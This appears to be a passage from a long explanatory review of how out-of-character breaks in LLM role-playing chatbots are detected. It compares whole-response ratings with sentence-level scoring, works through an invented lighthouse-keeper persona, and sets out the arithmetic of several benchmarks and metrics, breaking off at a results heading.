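# Overall ratings and segment-level detection of out-of-character behaviour in role-playing chatbots

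## What counts as out of character, and how are role-playing chatbots usually scored?

A role-playing chatbot is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to converse as a particular character. The character may come from a novel or from history, or the user may invent it. The description the chatbot is meant to follow is called its persona, and researchers call text that conflicts with the persona out of character (OOC). When researchers compare these chatbots, they usually give each whole response one grade or a few grades. But a response can run to many sentences, and a break in character may take up only one of them. Researchers now study whether the usual grades miss such breaks.

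*Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) lists game characters, virtual presenters, tutoring and psychological companionship among the uses of role-playing chatbots. It also cites a May 2025 count of more than 25 million monthly users and 18 million characters on Character.AI, one of the most popular services of this kind. The company was bankrupt by October 2026, as Harrison Dupré's *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (2026) reported. Many users of conversational AI are children. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) draws on a survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17, and the tweens in its title are those aged 9 to 12. Their share includes users of general chatbots, so it is only a loose upper bound on the share who use chatbots for role-play.

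### The persona and what conflicts with it

A developer or user writes the persona in a profile, which usually goes into the chatbot's prompt. *CharacterGLM* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind a family of Chinese role-playing models, divides the profile into attributes and behaviours. Attributes include the character's identity (name, age, occupation, home), interests, viewpoints, experiences, achievements, relationships and skills. Behaviours cover catchphrases, dialect, favourite words and general manner, such as gentleness or coldness. Attributes mainly affect what a character says and behaviours how the character says it, and a chatbot can get one right and the other wrong.

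Ines is an invented character who keeps a lighthouse in 1880. She is taciturn and distrusts strangers. There is no novel about her that a model could have learned from, so her profile is the only source of information about her.

Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, use OOC for any departure from the assigned persona. Their examples from Harry Potter are Voldemort sincerely apologising to humanity and Hermione skipping a class. Zhou and colleagues call a response OOC when it is inconsistent with the attributes or behaviours listed in the character's written profile, especially when it gets the period wrong, as when an ancient character talks about modern things. Relying on a profile makes a verdict easier to check, but it leaves open anything the profile doesn't address. If nothing in Ines's profile bears on cats, she can like or loathe them and stay in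 character.

Tabletop gamers used the phrase "out of character" (OOC) before chatbot researchers did, and they mean something different by it. In Dungeons & Dragons, a player sometimes speaks as the character and sometimes as themselves. Zhu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) had to separate the two when they assembled *FIREBALL*, a dataset of games played over a chat service. For example, a line in which a character named Filgo puts an uneasy hand on his axe is in character, while "BRB, going to the bathroom" is OOC. They trained a classifier to make this distinction, and it was right 94% of the time on 125 test lines. Players do nothing wrong by speaking out of character, but a chatbot has no player behind the character, so an OOC line counts as an error unless the user has asked it to stop the game.

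### Four kinds of break

**Trait.** Ines tells a man she has never seen before, "Keep the key, you've an honest face." The sentence is short enough for her, but the trust is out of character. *EvolvingWorld* (Zong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives LLM judges a similar example of a flaw, in which a cold, reserved character turns warm and effusive with nothing in the story to justify it. The story matters because characters can change. *ArcANE* (2026) points out that most benchmarks treat the character as a fixed target. Such a benchmark would wrongly penalise Ines for finally handing the key to a boatman she has dealt with for ten winters.

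**Knowledge or period.** Ines says, "Wireless says a gale by morning." The manner is right again, but there was no wireless in 1880. The limit is what the character could know, which may be far less than what the model knows. *CHARM* (2026) draws this distinction in its account of "character hallucination". A reply can therefore break character even if it is true and fits the period. In an example from *Staying in Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Inspector Lestrade confirms a deduction that Sherlock Holmes made at Baker Street. The deduction is correct, but Lestrade was not in the room. The paper's test has 4,386 multiple-choice questions from eight novels, each with an option to decline. A model without retrieved text declined only 38.2% of the questions that the character could not have answered.

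A line can be out of character in its **style**, even if the character would agree with it. Ines may well believe that the ocean is a stern teacher, but she would never say, "Permit me to observe, sir, that the ocean is the sternest of tutors." Zong and colleagues give a similar example, in which a character who speaks in short, gruff sentences breaks into an eloquent monologue. Style is harder to judge than period because a character can have more than one tone. Tang and colleagues note that Holmes, in the first chapter of his first novel, bursts out with "I've found it!" and moments later coolly deduces Watson's military past. A judge who expected only the cool reasoner would mark Conan Doyle's own line as out of character.

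**Speaking as an AI.** A chatbot might say, "As an AI, I can't climb the tower, but I'd be happy to describe the view." This is the closest a chatbot comes to what gamers mean by "out of character". Zong and colleagues tell their judge to penalise milder traces too, such as needless hedging, or a street tough who says "That's a really valid point". These milder cases overlap with the style category, and the four categories overlap in general. If Ines gushes at a visitor, she breaks both trait and style, so two careful judges could agree that the line is wrong but classify it differently.

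### Ratings for whole responses

Usually, a judge reads the profile, the conversation so far and the chatbot's new response, then rates the response on several qualities, commonly from 1 to 5. The result is a response-level rating. The judge may be a person or an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted or trained to grade another model's text.

CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark that Tu and colleagues published in 2024, is a good specimen. It contains 1,785 conversations with 77 characters from Chinese novels and scripts, and rates responses on twelve qualities in three groups. (A separate personality test makes a thirteenth measure.)

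| Dimension | Qualities rated |
|---|---|
| Conversational ability | Fluency, coherency, consistency |
| Character consistency | Knowledge exposure, knowledge accuracy, knowledge hallucination, persona behaviour, persona utterance |
| Role-playing attractiveness | Human-likeness, communication skills, expression diversity, empathy |

Only the middle row is directly about the persona. Ines's wireless should lower her mark for knowledge, but it doesn't make her less fluent, and a gushing welcome might well raise her mark for empathy.

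The ratings come from a reward model, an LLM judge that Tu and colleagues trained to predict human annotators' marks. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) still uses this model for CharacterEval, but prompts a general model, GPT-4o-mini, to act as the judge for another benchmark, CoSER.

*Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (Peng and Chen, 2026) reports average scores across five character-consistency qualities of 3.25 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.88 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. When Peng and Chen replaced the character's name in the prompt with a placeholder, GPT-4o's average fell to 2.79, with the largest drop on persona behaviour, from 2.84 to 2.61. The score for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B hardly changed. So part of a good score on a famous character can come from recognising the name, which would not happen with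 Ines. The averages also don't show which lines got worse, or whether a few responses got much worse while the rest stayed the same.

Each type of judge has known weaknesses. Wang and colleagues describe human marking as costly, subjective and hard to repeat, and say that reward models generalise poorly to characters unlike those they were trained on. They also cite 2024 work by Yuan and colleagues, who found that prompted LLM judges tend to reward polished language and play down fidelity to the character. A judge with that bias could score a well-written response highly even if it contradicted the character's profile.

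Researchers often use two statistics to check a judge. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 (perfectly opposed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfectly in step). Inter-annotator agreement measures how often independent people give the same items the same labels, usually corrected for matches expected by chance. For example, Shin and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores for single sentences with human judgements and found a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between 0.67 and 0.76, depending on the personality trait. Agreement among the human annotators (Fleiss' kappa) ranged from 0.74 to 0.96.

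### Labels for single turns

Finer grading was already in use in 2023, when Zhou and colleagues had ten annotators create two characters each and talk to eleven models playing each character, for at least 20 turns per conversation. The annotators rated the models from 1 to 5 after the conversations. Zhou and colleagues also had every turn labelled 1 or 0 for whether it was out of character, and for five other properties, including contradiction and repetition. The overall ratings can therefore be compared with the turn-level labels, which is still useful although the models have long been superseded.

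| Model | Consistency rating (1–5) | Turns out of character |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.33 | 3.5% |
| CharacterGLM-66B | 4.18 | 8.0% |
| MiniMax | 4.18 | 10.9% |
| Qwen | 4.03 | 6.0% |
| Xingchen | 3.88 | 18.8% |
| ERNIEBot | 3.88 | 23.5% |
| Claude-2 | 3.35 | 43.5% |
| ChatGLM2 | 2.73 | 52.5% |

Across all eleven models, the correlation between the two columns is about −0.95, so models with higher ratings tended to have fewer breaks. The overall rating separated good models from bad ones, but it was less informative among the better models. MiniMax got a higher consistency rating than Qwen despite having nearly twice the share of OOC turns. CharacterGLM-66B and MiniMax tied on consistency but differed by roughly a dozen OOC turns. These comparisons need some caution because 20 conversations of 20 turns give only about 400 turns per model, but even so, a model's OOC rate could not be inferred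 from its rating.

### From session to span

A turn label stops at the edge of the turn. In chat where a turn is a sentence or so, little is lost. With longer responses it is another matter. Suppose a stranger knocks at the lighthouse in bad weather, and the chatbot playing Ines produces this:

1. "State your business."
2. "Lamp wants oil before dark."
3. "You can stand by the stove."
4. "I'll check my phone for the weather."
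5. "Touch nothing."
6. "Oh, I'm so delighted you came, you wonderful man, do stay as long as you like!"

Four of the six sentences would pass. Sentence 4 breaks the period, and sentence 6 breaks both trait and style.

A judge can look for out-of-character behaviour in units of several sizes. The largest is the session, which is the whole conversation of many turns. *CPO* (2025) distinguishes benchmarks that grade single utterances, such as CharacterEval, from CharacterArena, which compares whole simulated conversations of 15 turns. The next largest unit is the response, here all six sentences together. A segment is anything smaller that a judge assesses on its own. It may be a sentence or line of dialogue, which Shin and colleagues call an "atomic unit". It may be a claim, which is a single statement that a judge can check against the profile; sentence 4 contains at least two, that Ines owns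 a phone and that she can use it to check the weather. It may also be a span, which is a marked stretch of words as short as "my phone". Spans suit flaw listing, where the judge names each error and the score is based on the list.

The failure rate depends on whether the judge scores whole responses or individual sentences. Ines's single response counts as one failure out of one, if the judge notices the problem at all. Scoring by sentence gives two failures out of six, or perhaps out of fewer, because many people could say "Touch nothing" and a strict judge might not count it as evidence about Ines.

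## How can one overall score hide a break in character?

Ines's six sentences could get a good rating for two different reasons. The judge might not notice that a woman who distrusts strangers has just called one "you wonderful man". Or the judge might notice, weigh that sentence against the other five, and still give a good rating. These explanations call for different remedies. A different way of combining the sentence scores would reveal a break the judge noticed, because those scores still contain the evidence, but no way of combining them can recover a break the judge missed. Only experiments can show how often judges miss breaks, but arithmetic can explain much of how combining scores hides them.

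### Averaging

Imagine a scale for how Ines treats strangers, from 1 (very reserved) to 5 (very effusive). Her profile puts her at 1. Shin and colleagues count a persona at the low end of a trait as matched when the score is below 2.33, roughly the bottom third of the scale. Suppose a response has n scored sentences, of which k are breaks that score 5, while the rest are perfectly in character and score 1. The mean is

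(1 × (n − k) + 5 × k) / n = 1 + 4k/n

This stays below 2.33 as long as k/n is less than about a third. In a 15-sentence response, Ines could gush four times and still pass with a mean of 2.07. A fifth gush would raise the mean to 2.33, and she would fail.

The sentences in her response to the stranger score 1, 1, 1, nothing, 1 and 5. The fourth, about the phone, gets no score because it is neither reserved nor effusive, so the anachronism doesn't affect the average. The other five average 1.8, which is a comfortable pass.

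That result depends partly on sentences unrelated to the break. Suppose a stricter judge gives no score to "Lamp wants oil before dark" and "Touch nothing" either. The remaining scores are 1, 1 and 5, with a mean of 2.33, so the response now fails, although the last sentence is just as bad as before. Conversely, a chatbot that has broken character can bring its average back to a passing level by continuing in character for long enough.

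An average can hide even more when the persona sits in the middle of the scale. A mean of 3 can come from sentences that all score 3, or from a text in which half score 1, half score 5 and none matches the persona. Shin and colleagues illustrate this with two short essays that GPT-4o wrote as someone "neither extrovert nor introvert". One describes a steady, uneventful day, while the other swings between enjoying company and wanting to be alone.

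Length matters too. Suppose each sentence has a 3% chance of being a break, regardless of the others. A response of n sentences is then free of breaks with probability 0.97ⁿ, and contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.97ⁿ. For 15 sentences, that is 37%. But the number of breaks that the mean can absorb grows with the response, so the chance of failing goes the other way:

| Scored sentences | Chance of at least one break | Breaks needed to fail | Chance that the mean fails |
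|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 1 | 9% |
| 6 | 17% | 2 | 1.2% |
| 15 | 37% | 5 | 0.006% |
| 30 | 60% | 10 | about 0.000001% |

Real breaks probably cluster, as when a chatbot slips into its assistant manner and stays there. At the same 3% rate, fewer responses would then contain breaks, but each of those would contain more, and the mean would reveal some of them. An overall score can also hide breaks in a conversation. GPT-4 had a high consistency rating in the CharacterGLM test, but 3.5% of its turns were out of character. At that rate, about half of 20-turn conversations would contain at least one break if breaks were independent.

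### Other ways to summarise the same judgements

A mean is only one way to turn sentence scores into a grade. We can compare methods using three responses from Ines. Response A, the one above without the phone, has four sentences in character and one that gushes. Response B has two sentences in character and three that are slightly too friendly, each scoring 3. Response C repeats A's pattern twice, so it has ten sentences, two of which gush. Severity weighting deducts 1 point for a slight lapse and 5 for a glaring one.

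| Summary (lower is better) | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.8 | A and C tie, then B |
| Worst sentence | 5 | 3 | 5 | B, then A and C tie |
| Number of breaks | 1 | 3 | 2 | A, C, B |
| Severity-weighted total | 5 | 3 | 10 | B, A, C |

The four summaries put the responses in four different orders, although the judgements of the individual sentences are the same throughout.

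Grading a response by its worst sentence (the minimum score, on scales where high is good) prevents good sentences from diluting a bad one. But it treats one gushing sentence the same as ten, and a single mistaken judgement can decide the grade. By the formula above, a judge who wrongly flags 3% of good sentences would fail 37% of flawless 15-sentence responses. Counting breaks is less harsh, but it ranks A ahead of B because it ignores how bad each break is.

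Severity weighting deals with that, but it requires choosing the weights. Machine translation research has the most experience with this, and its annual conference, WMT, has run large human evaluations since 2006. A common formula deducts 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) instead rates each error from 1 to 4 and adds up the ratings, so the worst possible error counts only as much as four trivial ones. Totals also grow with the length of the text. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) point out that a passage with two major errors scores −10 under the common formula, while the same passage repeated twice scores −20, though the translation is no worse. Dividing by length removes this effect but brings dilution back, and A and C would tie again. *LQM* (2026) adds up the errors first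 and divides only once, which stops short sentences from distorting the rate, but a rare error still counts for little.

A grader can also combine an average with a veto. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) does this for translations of Galen, the ancient Greek physician. Three models produced 30 translations of one technical text. Six scored between 87 and 94 for total quality, enough for a low pass, but contained critical errors. A second scheme failed any translation with a critical error, which reversed a fifth of the verdicts even though the judgments of individual errors stayed the same.

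### Judges who don't average

All this assumes that someone computes the grade from separate scores. A judge who reads a whole response and gives it one number may not work that way. The judge might give the lowest mark because of one sentence, such as "As an AI, I can't climb the tower", however good the other sentences are.

When Kocmi and colleagues had raters mark errors and then give an overall score, the weights that best fitted those scores counted a major error about 4.8 times as heavily as a minor one. Raw error counts also matched the scores better than counts divided by length, which suggests that raters were not simply averaging over the text. Automatic metrics can behave similarly. *Penalizing Length* (2025) placed an error at the start of a translated passage and then added increasing amounts of error-free text. With a minor error, the score of one widely used metric drifted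 about as much as it did for text with no errors, but with a major error it drifted less.

The position of a break may also affect the overall score. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) compared crowdworkers' ratings of single turns with their final ratings of the conversation, and later turns tended to predict the final rating better. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) found that a successful suggestion in the last turn had more weight than the turns before it. By contrast, *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) gives more weight to early turns, citing 2025 work by Gooding and Grefenstette on how people perceive an interaction. Ines's gush comes last, so it could lower her score by more or less than an average would suggest, but none of these studies looked at sentences within a response.

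Bad turns often occur in conversations that are rated well overall. In the user-satisfaction study, 43% of the turns that raters found not fully relevant came from conversations they rated satisfactory, compared with 96% of relevant turns. Irrelevance is a milder fault than a break in character, so these figures don't apply directly to character breaks.

Even if a judge deducts a little for a break in character, the deduction could easily be lost in the noise of its overall ratings. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had LLM judges rate each response ten times. At least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent score for that response, and the scores bunched near the top of the scale, with many ties.

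### When one mark covers several qualities

Averaging over sentences hides where a break occurs. An overall rating also averages over qualities, so unrelated ones can mask poor fidelity to the persona. *TRACE BENCH* (2026), a role-playing benchmark from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, calls this "criterion entanglement", where fluency, helpfulness, length, theatricality and fidelity merge into one impression. Ines's gushing could raise her score because it is warm, even though that warmth is out of character for her.

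Asking for several marks, as CharacterEval does, may not solve this problem, because the marks may not be independent. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analysed 12,000 judgements in which GPT-4o rated answers for correctness, safety, completeness, conciseness and style. In a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying scores that could account for many observed ones, correctness, completeness and style all followed a single factor closely, with loadings above 0.8. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o failed to distinguish them, because answers that are good in one respect are often good in others.

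Psychologists call this confusion a halo effect, and Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate it from real differences in quality. Twelve LLM judges scored 2,377 student essays, and Sunkavalli measured how far their sub-scores moved together beyond what a statistical model of the essays could explain. Sub-scores from a single request reflected a common impression, and making a separate request for each quality halved the effect. There was no credible evidence that the LLMs were worse in this respect than trained human raters, so replacing the LLM with a person would not obviously fix the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also has its LLM judges score one criterion at a time in its main runs. For Ines, that would mean asking about her reserve and her charm in separate requests.

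A benchmark can mark each requirement separately and still combine the marks into one score. TRACE Bench turns each character's profile into a checklist, and a second model plays the user and steers the conversation until every requirement has come up. A chatbot that violates a requirement once fails it, whatever it does later. However, the character-consistency score is the share of requirements met, which averages the results, and it makes up only 45% of the overall score. Another 5% is for remembering what the user said, and the remaining half is for language quality, length and variety.

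This mixture has a large effect. MiniMax's M2-HER and Mistral's Ministral-3-14B have the same character-consistency score, 87.82, but their overall scores are 91.03 and 78.55, which put them 13th and 19th out of 26 models. Nearly all of the gap comes from language quality and length. Readers who care about fidelity can't judge it from the overall ranking, but they can check the separate scores, which TRACE Bench publishes.

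### Marks without evidence

If nobody asks Ines about the weather or the news, and she never mentions a phone or a wireless, a judge whose form includes "knowledge" still has to give her a mark for it. TRACE Bench calls this "evaluation blindness". The mark is based on no evidence, although the response hides no break in character.

The TRACE Bench team checked how many character requirements came up in 95 public conversations, each 102 messages long, in which MiniMax's M2 model played a character. The character profiles yielded 1,112 requirements, of which 292 never came up, leaving coverage at 73.74%. The team then had its simulated user hold new conversations with the same model and characters, steering towards requirements that were still untested. Coverage reached 99.91% within 65 messages.

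| | Requirements met | Requirements violated | Never properly tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free conversation, 102 messages | 796 | 24 | 292 |
| Steered conversation, up to 65 messages | 926 | 185 | 1 |

M2 met 97% of the requirements that came up in free conversation, but 83% of those that came up when the simulated user steered. Ordinary users might not see that many failures, because the steering deliberately targets weak spots. Still, the drop shows that a clean record can be weak evidence that a chatbot will stay in character. One free conversation had an average judge score of 99.5, though it touched on only five of the character's nine requirements. The character's mafia secrets never came up because the conversation had moved on to an old photograph.

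An LLM decided whether each requirement had come up, so these numbers depend on its judgement. Seven people checked 600 verdicts from the benchmark's main runs, and their majority vote matched 93% of them.

In *CHARACTERBENCH*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) had already approached the same difficulty by separating dense qualities, such as human-likeness, which show in every response, from sparse ones, which show only when the conversation calls for them. In their example, a user says "You must have sacrificed a lot" and the character answers that it was all worth it. The answer reveals a view, but nothing about the character's memory or the limits of its knowledge. They classify memory, knowledge, persona and emotion as sparse, and morality and believability as dense. This classification is debatable in places. For instance, they count manner of speech as part of the persona and therefore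 sparse, but Ines's curtness should be noticeable in nearly everything she says.

For each sparse quality, they chose a fact from the profile or the conversation and wrote a question based on it. For example, a character from seventeenth-century England might be asked whether he is familiar with computers. The resulting benchmark has 22,859 human-scored responses covering 3,956 characters and eleven qualities.

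The team trained its own LLM judge with and without telling it which fact was at stake, and the information helped a great deal for memory and factual accuracy. In English, the judge's correlation with human scores for memory was 0.81 with the target fact and 0.33 without it. For factual accuracy the figures were 0.88 and 0.39, but for the limits of a character's knowledge the difference was small, at 0.65 and 0.61. A judge may notice an anachronism without being told which fact to check, but it cannot easily spot a false memory without knowing which earlier remark to compare it with.

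Zhou, Huang and colleagues also compared benchmark rankings of ten models with a ranking by people who had talked to them. Their benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the human ranking, compared with 0.21 for CharacterEval. The comparison was small, with ten annotators playing opposite two characters each. The human ranking came from overall ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, so the comparison can't show whether either benchmark is good at finding breaks that such ratings miss.

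### What finer annotation changed in chat and translation

Researchers in neighbouring fields have compared overall ratings with more detailed labels on the same texts. Neither of the two main studies involved assigned personas, but both had far more human judgements than most role-playing research.

Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, collected 400 conversations between students and four chatbots, with about 30 turns each. Trained annotators rated every conversation, and each chatbot turn within it, from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including consistency. They also compared pairs of conversations. In the new method, ABC-Eval, they answered yes-or-no questions about sixteen behaviours in each chatbot turn, such as whether the chatbot contradicted itself, ignored the user or got a fact wrong.

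Annotators agreed more on most of the yes-or-no labels than on most of the ratings. The labels also distinguished the chatbots better. Of the six possible pairs of the four chatbots, five differed significantly in their rate of self-contradiction. Consistency ratings differed significantly in only two pairs, whether annotators rated whole conversations or single turns. Asking about a definite fault therefore seems to have mattered more than asking about a smaller piece of text.

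The labels' advantage was uneven. Labels for contradicting the user separated only one pair, and ratings of relevance did about as well as the matching labels. The final set of labels also took longer, with a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation against 2.8 minutes for the whole-conversation ratings. Finch and colleagues accept that the quicker ratings may be the best choice for measuring overall quality, and recommend the labels for finding particular strengths and weaknesses. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (2023) later used 1,634 of the labelled responses to test automatic detectors.

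In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-evaluated translations from the 2020 WMT conference. They used 1,418 passages translated from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English. Each passage had ten translations, some by people and the rest by machines. Professional translators marked up to five errors per passage using the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scheme. A minor error usually carried a penalty of 1 point, a major error 5, and a passage too garbled to analyse 25.

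The rankings changed sharply when they were based on marked errors. The conference's overall ratings had put one human translation into German last of ten, perhaps because linguists had paraphrased it so heavily that it no longer followed the English word for word. The new ranking put it third, behind two other human translations and ahead of every machine translation. A human translation from Chinese rose from last of nine in the conference's ratings to second of ten.

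But the raters had changed along with the method. The conference had used crowdworkers for Chinese and a mix of researchers and translators for German. Freitag and colleagues therefore asked a separate group of professionals for overall ratings from 0 to 6. These ratings also put the human translations on top, and ranked the machines much as the marked errors did. The two methods agreed far less on individual passages, with a rank correlation of about 0.5, though some of that disagreement is bound to be ordinary variation between raters. Skilled people could evidently compare systems with overall ratings, but the ratings were a poor guide to which passages contained the errors.

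Kocmi and colleagues later tried combining the two methods. Their raters first marked errors as major or minor, without classifying them further, and then gave the passage a score from 0 to 100. The resulting ranking of systems agreed with a high-quality MQM ranking on 94.9% of system pairs, the same rate as a fresh round of MQM annotation. The raters' own final scores matched the MQM results better than totals computed from the errors they had marked. An overall score can evidently work well if the rater has looked for errors first.

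The newest study suggests that how carefully the rater checks may matter most. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) gave professional translators as much time as they wanted to annotate English-to-Russian translations from the 2024 conference. The table compares the translators' annotations with the conference's original ones and with those of in-house annotators, who used the conference's method but were less qualified than the professionals.

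| Annotators | Median time per passage | Errors found per passage | Distinct groups among 8 systems, by overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 2 |
| In-house | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 6 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 7 |

The professionals' separate marks for accuracy and fluency suggested that the best machines may now be more accurate than human translators but less fluent, a difference that a single score would hide. Scoring by marked errors separated all eight systems, one more than the professionals' overall scores did, but the improvement from better annotators was much larger. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) similarly found that evaluations improved when expert raters went over an existing set of marked errors a second time. In translation, then, much of the apparent weakness of overall scores came from raters missing errors.

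## How does sentence-level scoring work, and what did it catch?

Professional translators took more than six minutes to mark the errors in one passage. That is too slow for checking tens of thousands of chatbot responses, so in June 2025 Shin and colleagues at KAIST, a Korean university, published a way to automate the detection of out-of-character behaviour. Their program splits a response into sentences, has GPT-4o score each sentence for a personality trait, and computes three measures from the scores. They took the idea of scoring small units of text from research on factual accuracy.

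### Borrowing from fact-checking

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had language models write biographies of 183 people. Annotators broke each biography into atomic facts, which are short sentences with one piece of information each, and a second group checked the facts against Wikipedia. The score is a simple share:

FActScore = supported facts / all facts

ChatGPT averaged 58%. A biography with one wrong date therefore gets a much better score than one that is wrong throughout.

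The calculation assumes that whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, keeps these assumptions. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting them, but personas fit them less well. Two careful readers could disagree about whether Ines's "You can stand by the stove" is reserved or mildly hospitable, and that sentence would count as much as her gushing at the end.

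FActScore also ignores what a text leaves out, so a model can raise its score by stating fewer facts. Similarly, a chatbot playing Ines could get full marks for replying only "State your business."

Shin and colleagues define an atomic unit as the smallest piece of text that conveys something about the persona, but in their experiments they use whole sentences. This is coarser than the method they borrowed from Min and colleagues, who had rejected sentences because ChatGPT's contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts. Sentences can also mix traits. One of the essays that GPT-4o wrote as someone "neither extrovert nor introvert" contains the line "Morning coffee with friends was fun, but honestly, a bit draining", which suggests both extroversion and introversion.

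### From six sentences to three numbers

GPT-4o rates one sentence at a time. For extraversion, it chooses a score from 1 (very introverted) to 5 (very extroverted), or "None of the above" if the sentence gives no evidence either way. The program drops sentences labelled "None of the above", such as "What a whirlwind few weeks it's been!" When the text is an answer to an interview question, GPT-4o also sees the question. For essays and social media posts, the published prompt contains only the sentence.

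Ines's response to the stranger again scores 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5 for effusiveness, and the sentence about the phone has no score.

**Atomic-level accuracy (ACC_atom)** is the share of scored sentences that match the persona:

ACC_atom = (1/n) × Σ 1(sᵢ = s_target)

Here n is the number of scored sentences and sᵢ is the score of sentence i. The term 1(…) equals 1 if the score falls in the persona's band and 0 otherwise. The bands divide the scale into thirds, at 2.33 and 3.67. Since GPT-4o gives whole numbers, a 1 or 2 matches a low persona and a 4 or 5 matches a high one, but only a 3 matches a neutral one. Ines is a low persona and four of her five sentences match, so her ACC_atom is 0.80.

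**Atomic-level internal consistency (IC_atom)** measures how much the scores vary within one response:

IC_atom = 1 − SD × 2 / (max − min)

SD is the standard deviation of the sentence scores, and max and min are the ends of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, IC_atom is 1 − SD/2. Ines's mean is 1.8, with four sentences 0.8 below it and one 3.2 above. The average squared distance is (4 × 0.64 + 10.24) / 5 = 2.56, so SD is √2.56 = 1.6 and her IC_atom is 1 − 1.6/2 = 0.20. IC_atom is lowest, at 0, only when half the sentences score 1 and half score 5.

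**Atomic-level retest consistency (RC_atom)** compares several responses to the same prompt. It uses the earth mover's distance (EMD), which treats two sets of scores as two piles of earth and asks how much work it would take to reshape one into the other. The work is the share of earth moved times the distance it travels. Suppose the chatbot answers the stranger again, and this time all of Ines's scored sentences get 1. To turn the first set of scores into the second, we have to move one fifth of the pile from 5 to 1, a distance of 4, so the EMD is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The formula averages the EMD over every pair of responses and rescales it:

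RC_atom = (1 − average EMD / (max − min)) × 2 − 1

On this scale, that equals 1 − EMD/2, which gives Ines 0.60. Identical sets of scores give 1, and the most different sets possible give −1.

The three measures have to be read together. If the chatbot gushed in one out of five sentences every time, its RC_atom would be a perfect 1. If it gushed in every sentence, IC_atom would also be 1, and only ACC_atom, which would be 0, would show the problem.

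None of them would reveal the phone, because the sentence mentioning it has no score. Scoring her for another trait wouldn't help, since the phone conflicts with the century she lives in, not her personality.

A trait scorer can also miss it when a chatbot speaks as an AI. When Shin and colleagues told Claude 3 Sonnet to be "neither emotionally stable nor neurotic", it said in one answer that it analyses information "to provide well-reasoned outputs". GPT-4o gave all three sentences of that answer a 5 for emotional stability. Those scores didn't match the neutral persona, but the same robotic answer would have received full marks for accuracy and internal consistency if Claude had been playing an emotionally stable person.

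ACC_atom is itself an average, so the other sentences dilute the effect of any one sentence. The table shows how a single gushing sentence affects the score when all the other scored sentences are perfectly reserved.

| Scored sentences, including one gush | Mean score | ACC_atom | IC_atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 15 | 1.27 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 1.13 | 0.97 | 0.64 |

IC_atom changes more because squaring the distances gives extra weight to extreme scores. But an IC_atom of 0.50 can occur without a glaring break in character, since a text whose sentence scores alternate between 2 and 4 gets the same value. Finding the out-of-character sentence requires the list of sentence scores, which is arguably the program's most useful output.

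### The experiment

The personas were based on the Big Five, psychologists' standard model of personality, which covers openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism). Shin and colleagues wrote a high, a neutral and a low persona for each trait, fifteen in all. Each was only a short phrase, such as "introverted person" or "neither extroverted nor introverted person". They had no name, history or century, so they were much less detailed than Ines.

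Models playing these personas completed three writing tasks. In the interviews, they answered ten questions adapted from a personality questionnaire, each in under 100 words. In the essays, which were 200 to 300 words long, they described how the writer would react to a situation. The extraversion essay was about being at a party full of strangers when the writer's friend is late, and the agreeableness essay was about a housemate who has repainted the writer's bedroom without asking. The third task was a Facebook status update covering topics such as work, family and romantic life.

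Twelve models did each task 30 times as each persona, for 16,200 runs in all. Three were base models, which continue text and have little or no training in following instructions. The other nine, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, were tuned to follow instructions. The newest version dates from August 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how well today's chatbots hold a persona.

Six annotators checked GPT-4o's scoring on 250 pairs of sentences, 50 for each trait. The two sentences in each pair had different scores, and the annotators chose the one that showed more of the trait. The correlations between their choices and GPT-4o's scores were 0.67 to 0.76. If these correlations count agreements minus disagreements, the annotators agreed with GPT-4o about 84% to 88% of the time. Some choices were easy. For example, one published pair contrasts a sentence about thriving on social interactions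 with one about finding energy in solitude.

The check supports GPT-4o's ordering of sentences, but it doesn't establish where neutral begins, because the annotators never had to call a sentence neutral. It also didn't cover the dropped sentences. Most importantly, nobody labelled any sentence as a break in character, so we can't tell from this study what share of real breaks the method finds or how often it flags a sentence that a reader would accept.

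### Results by task and persona

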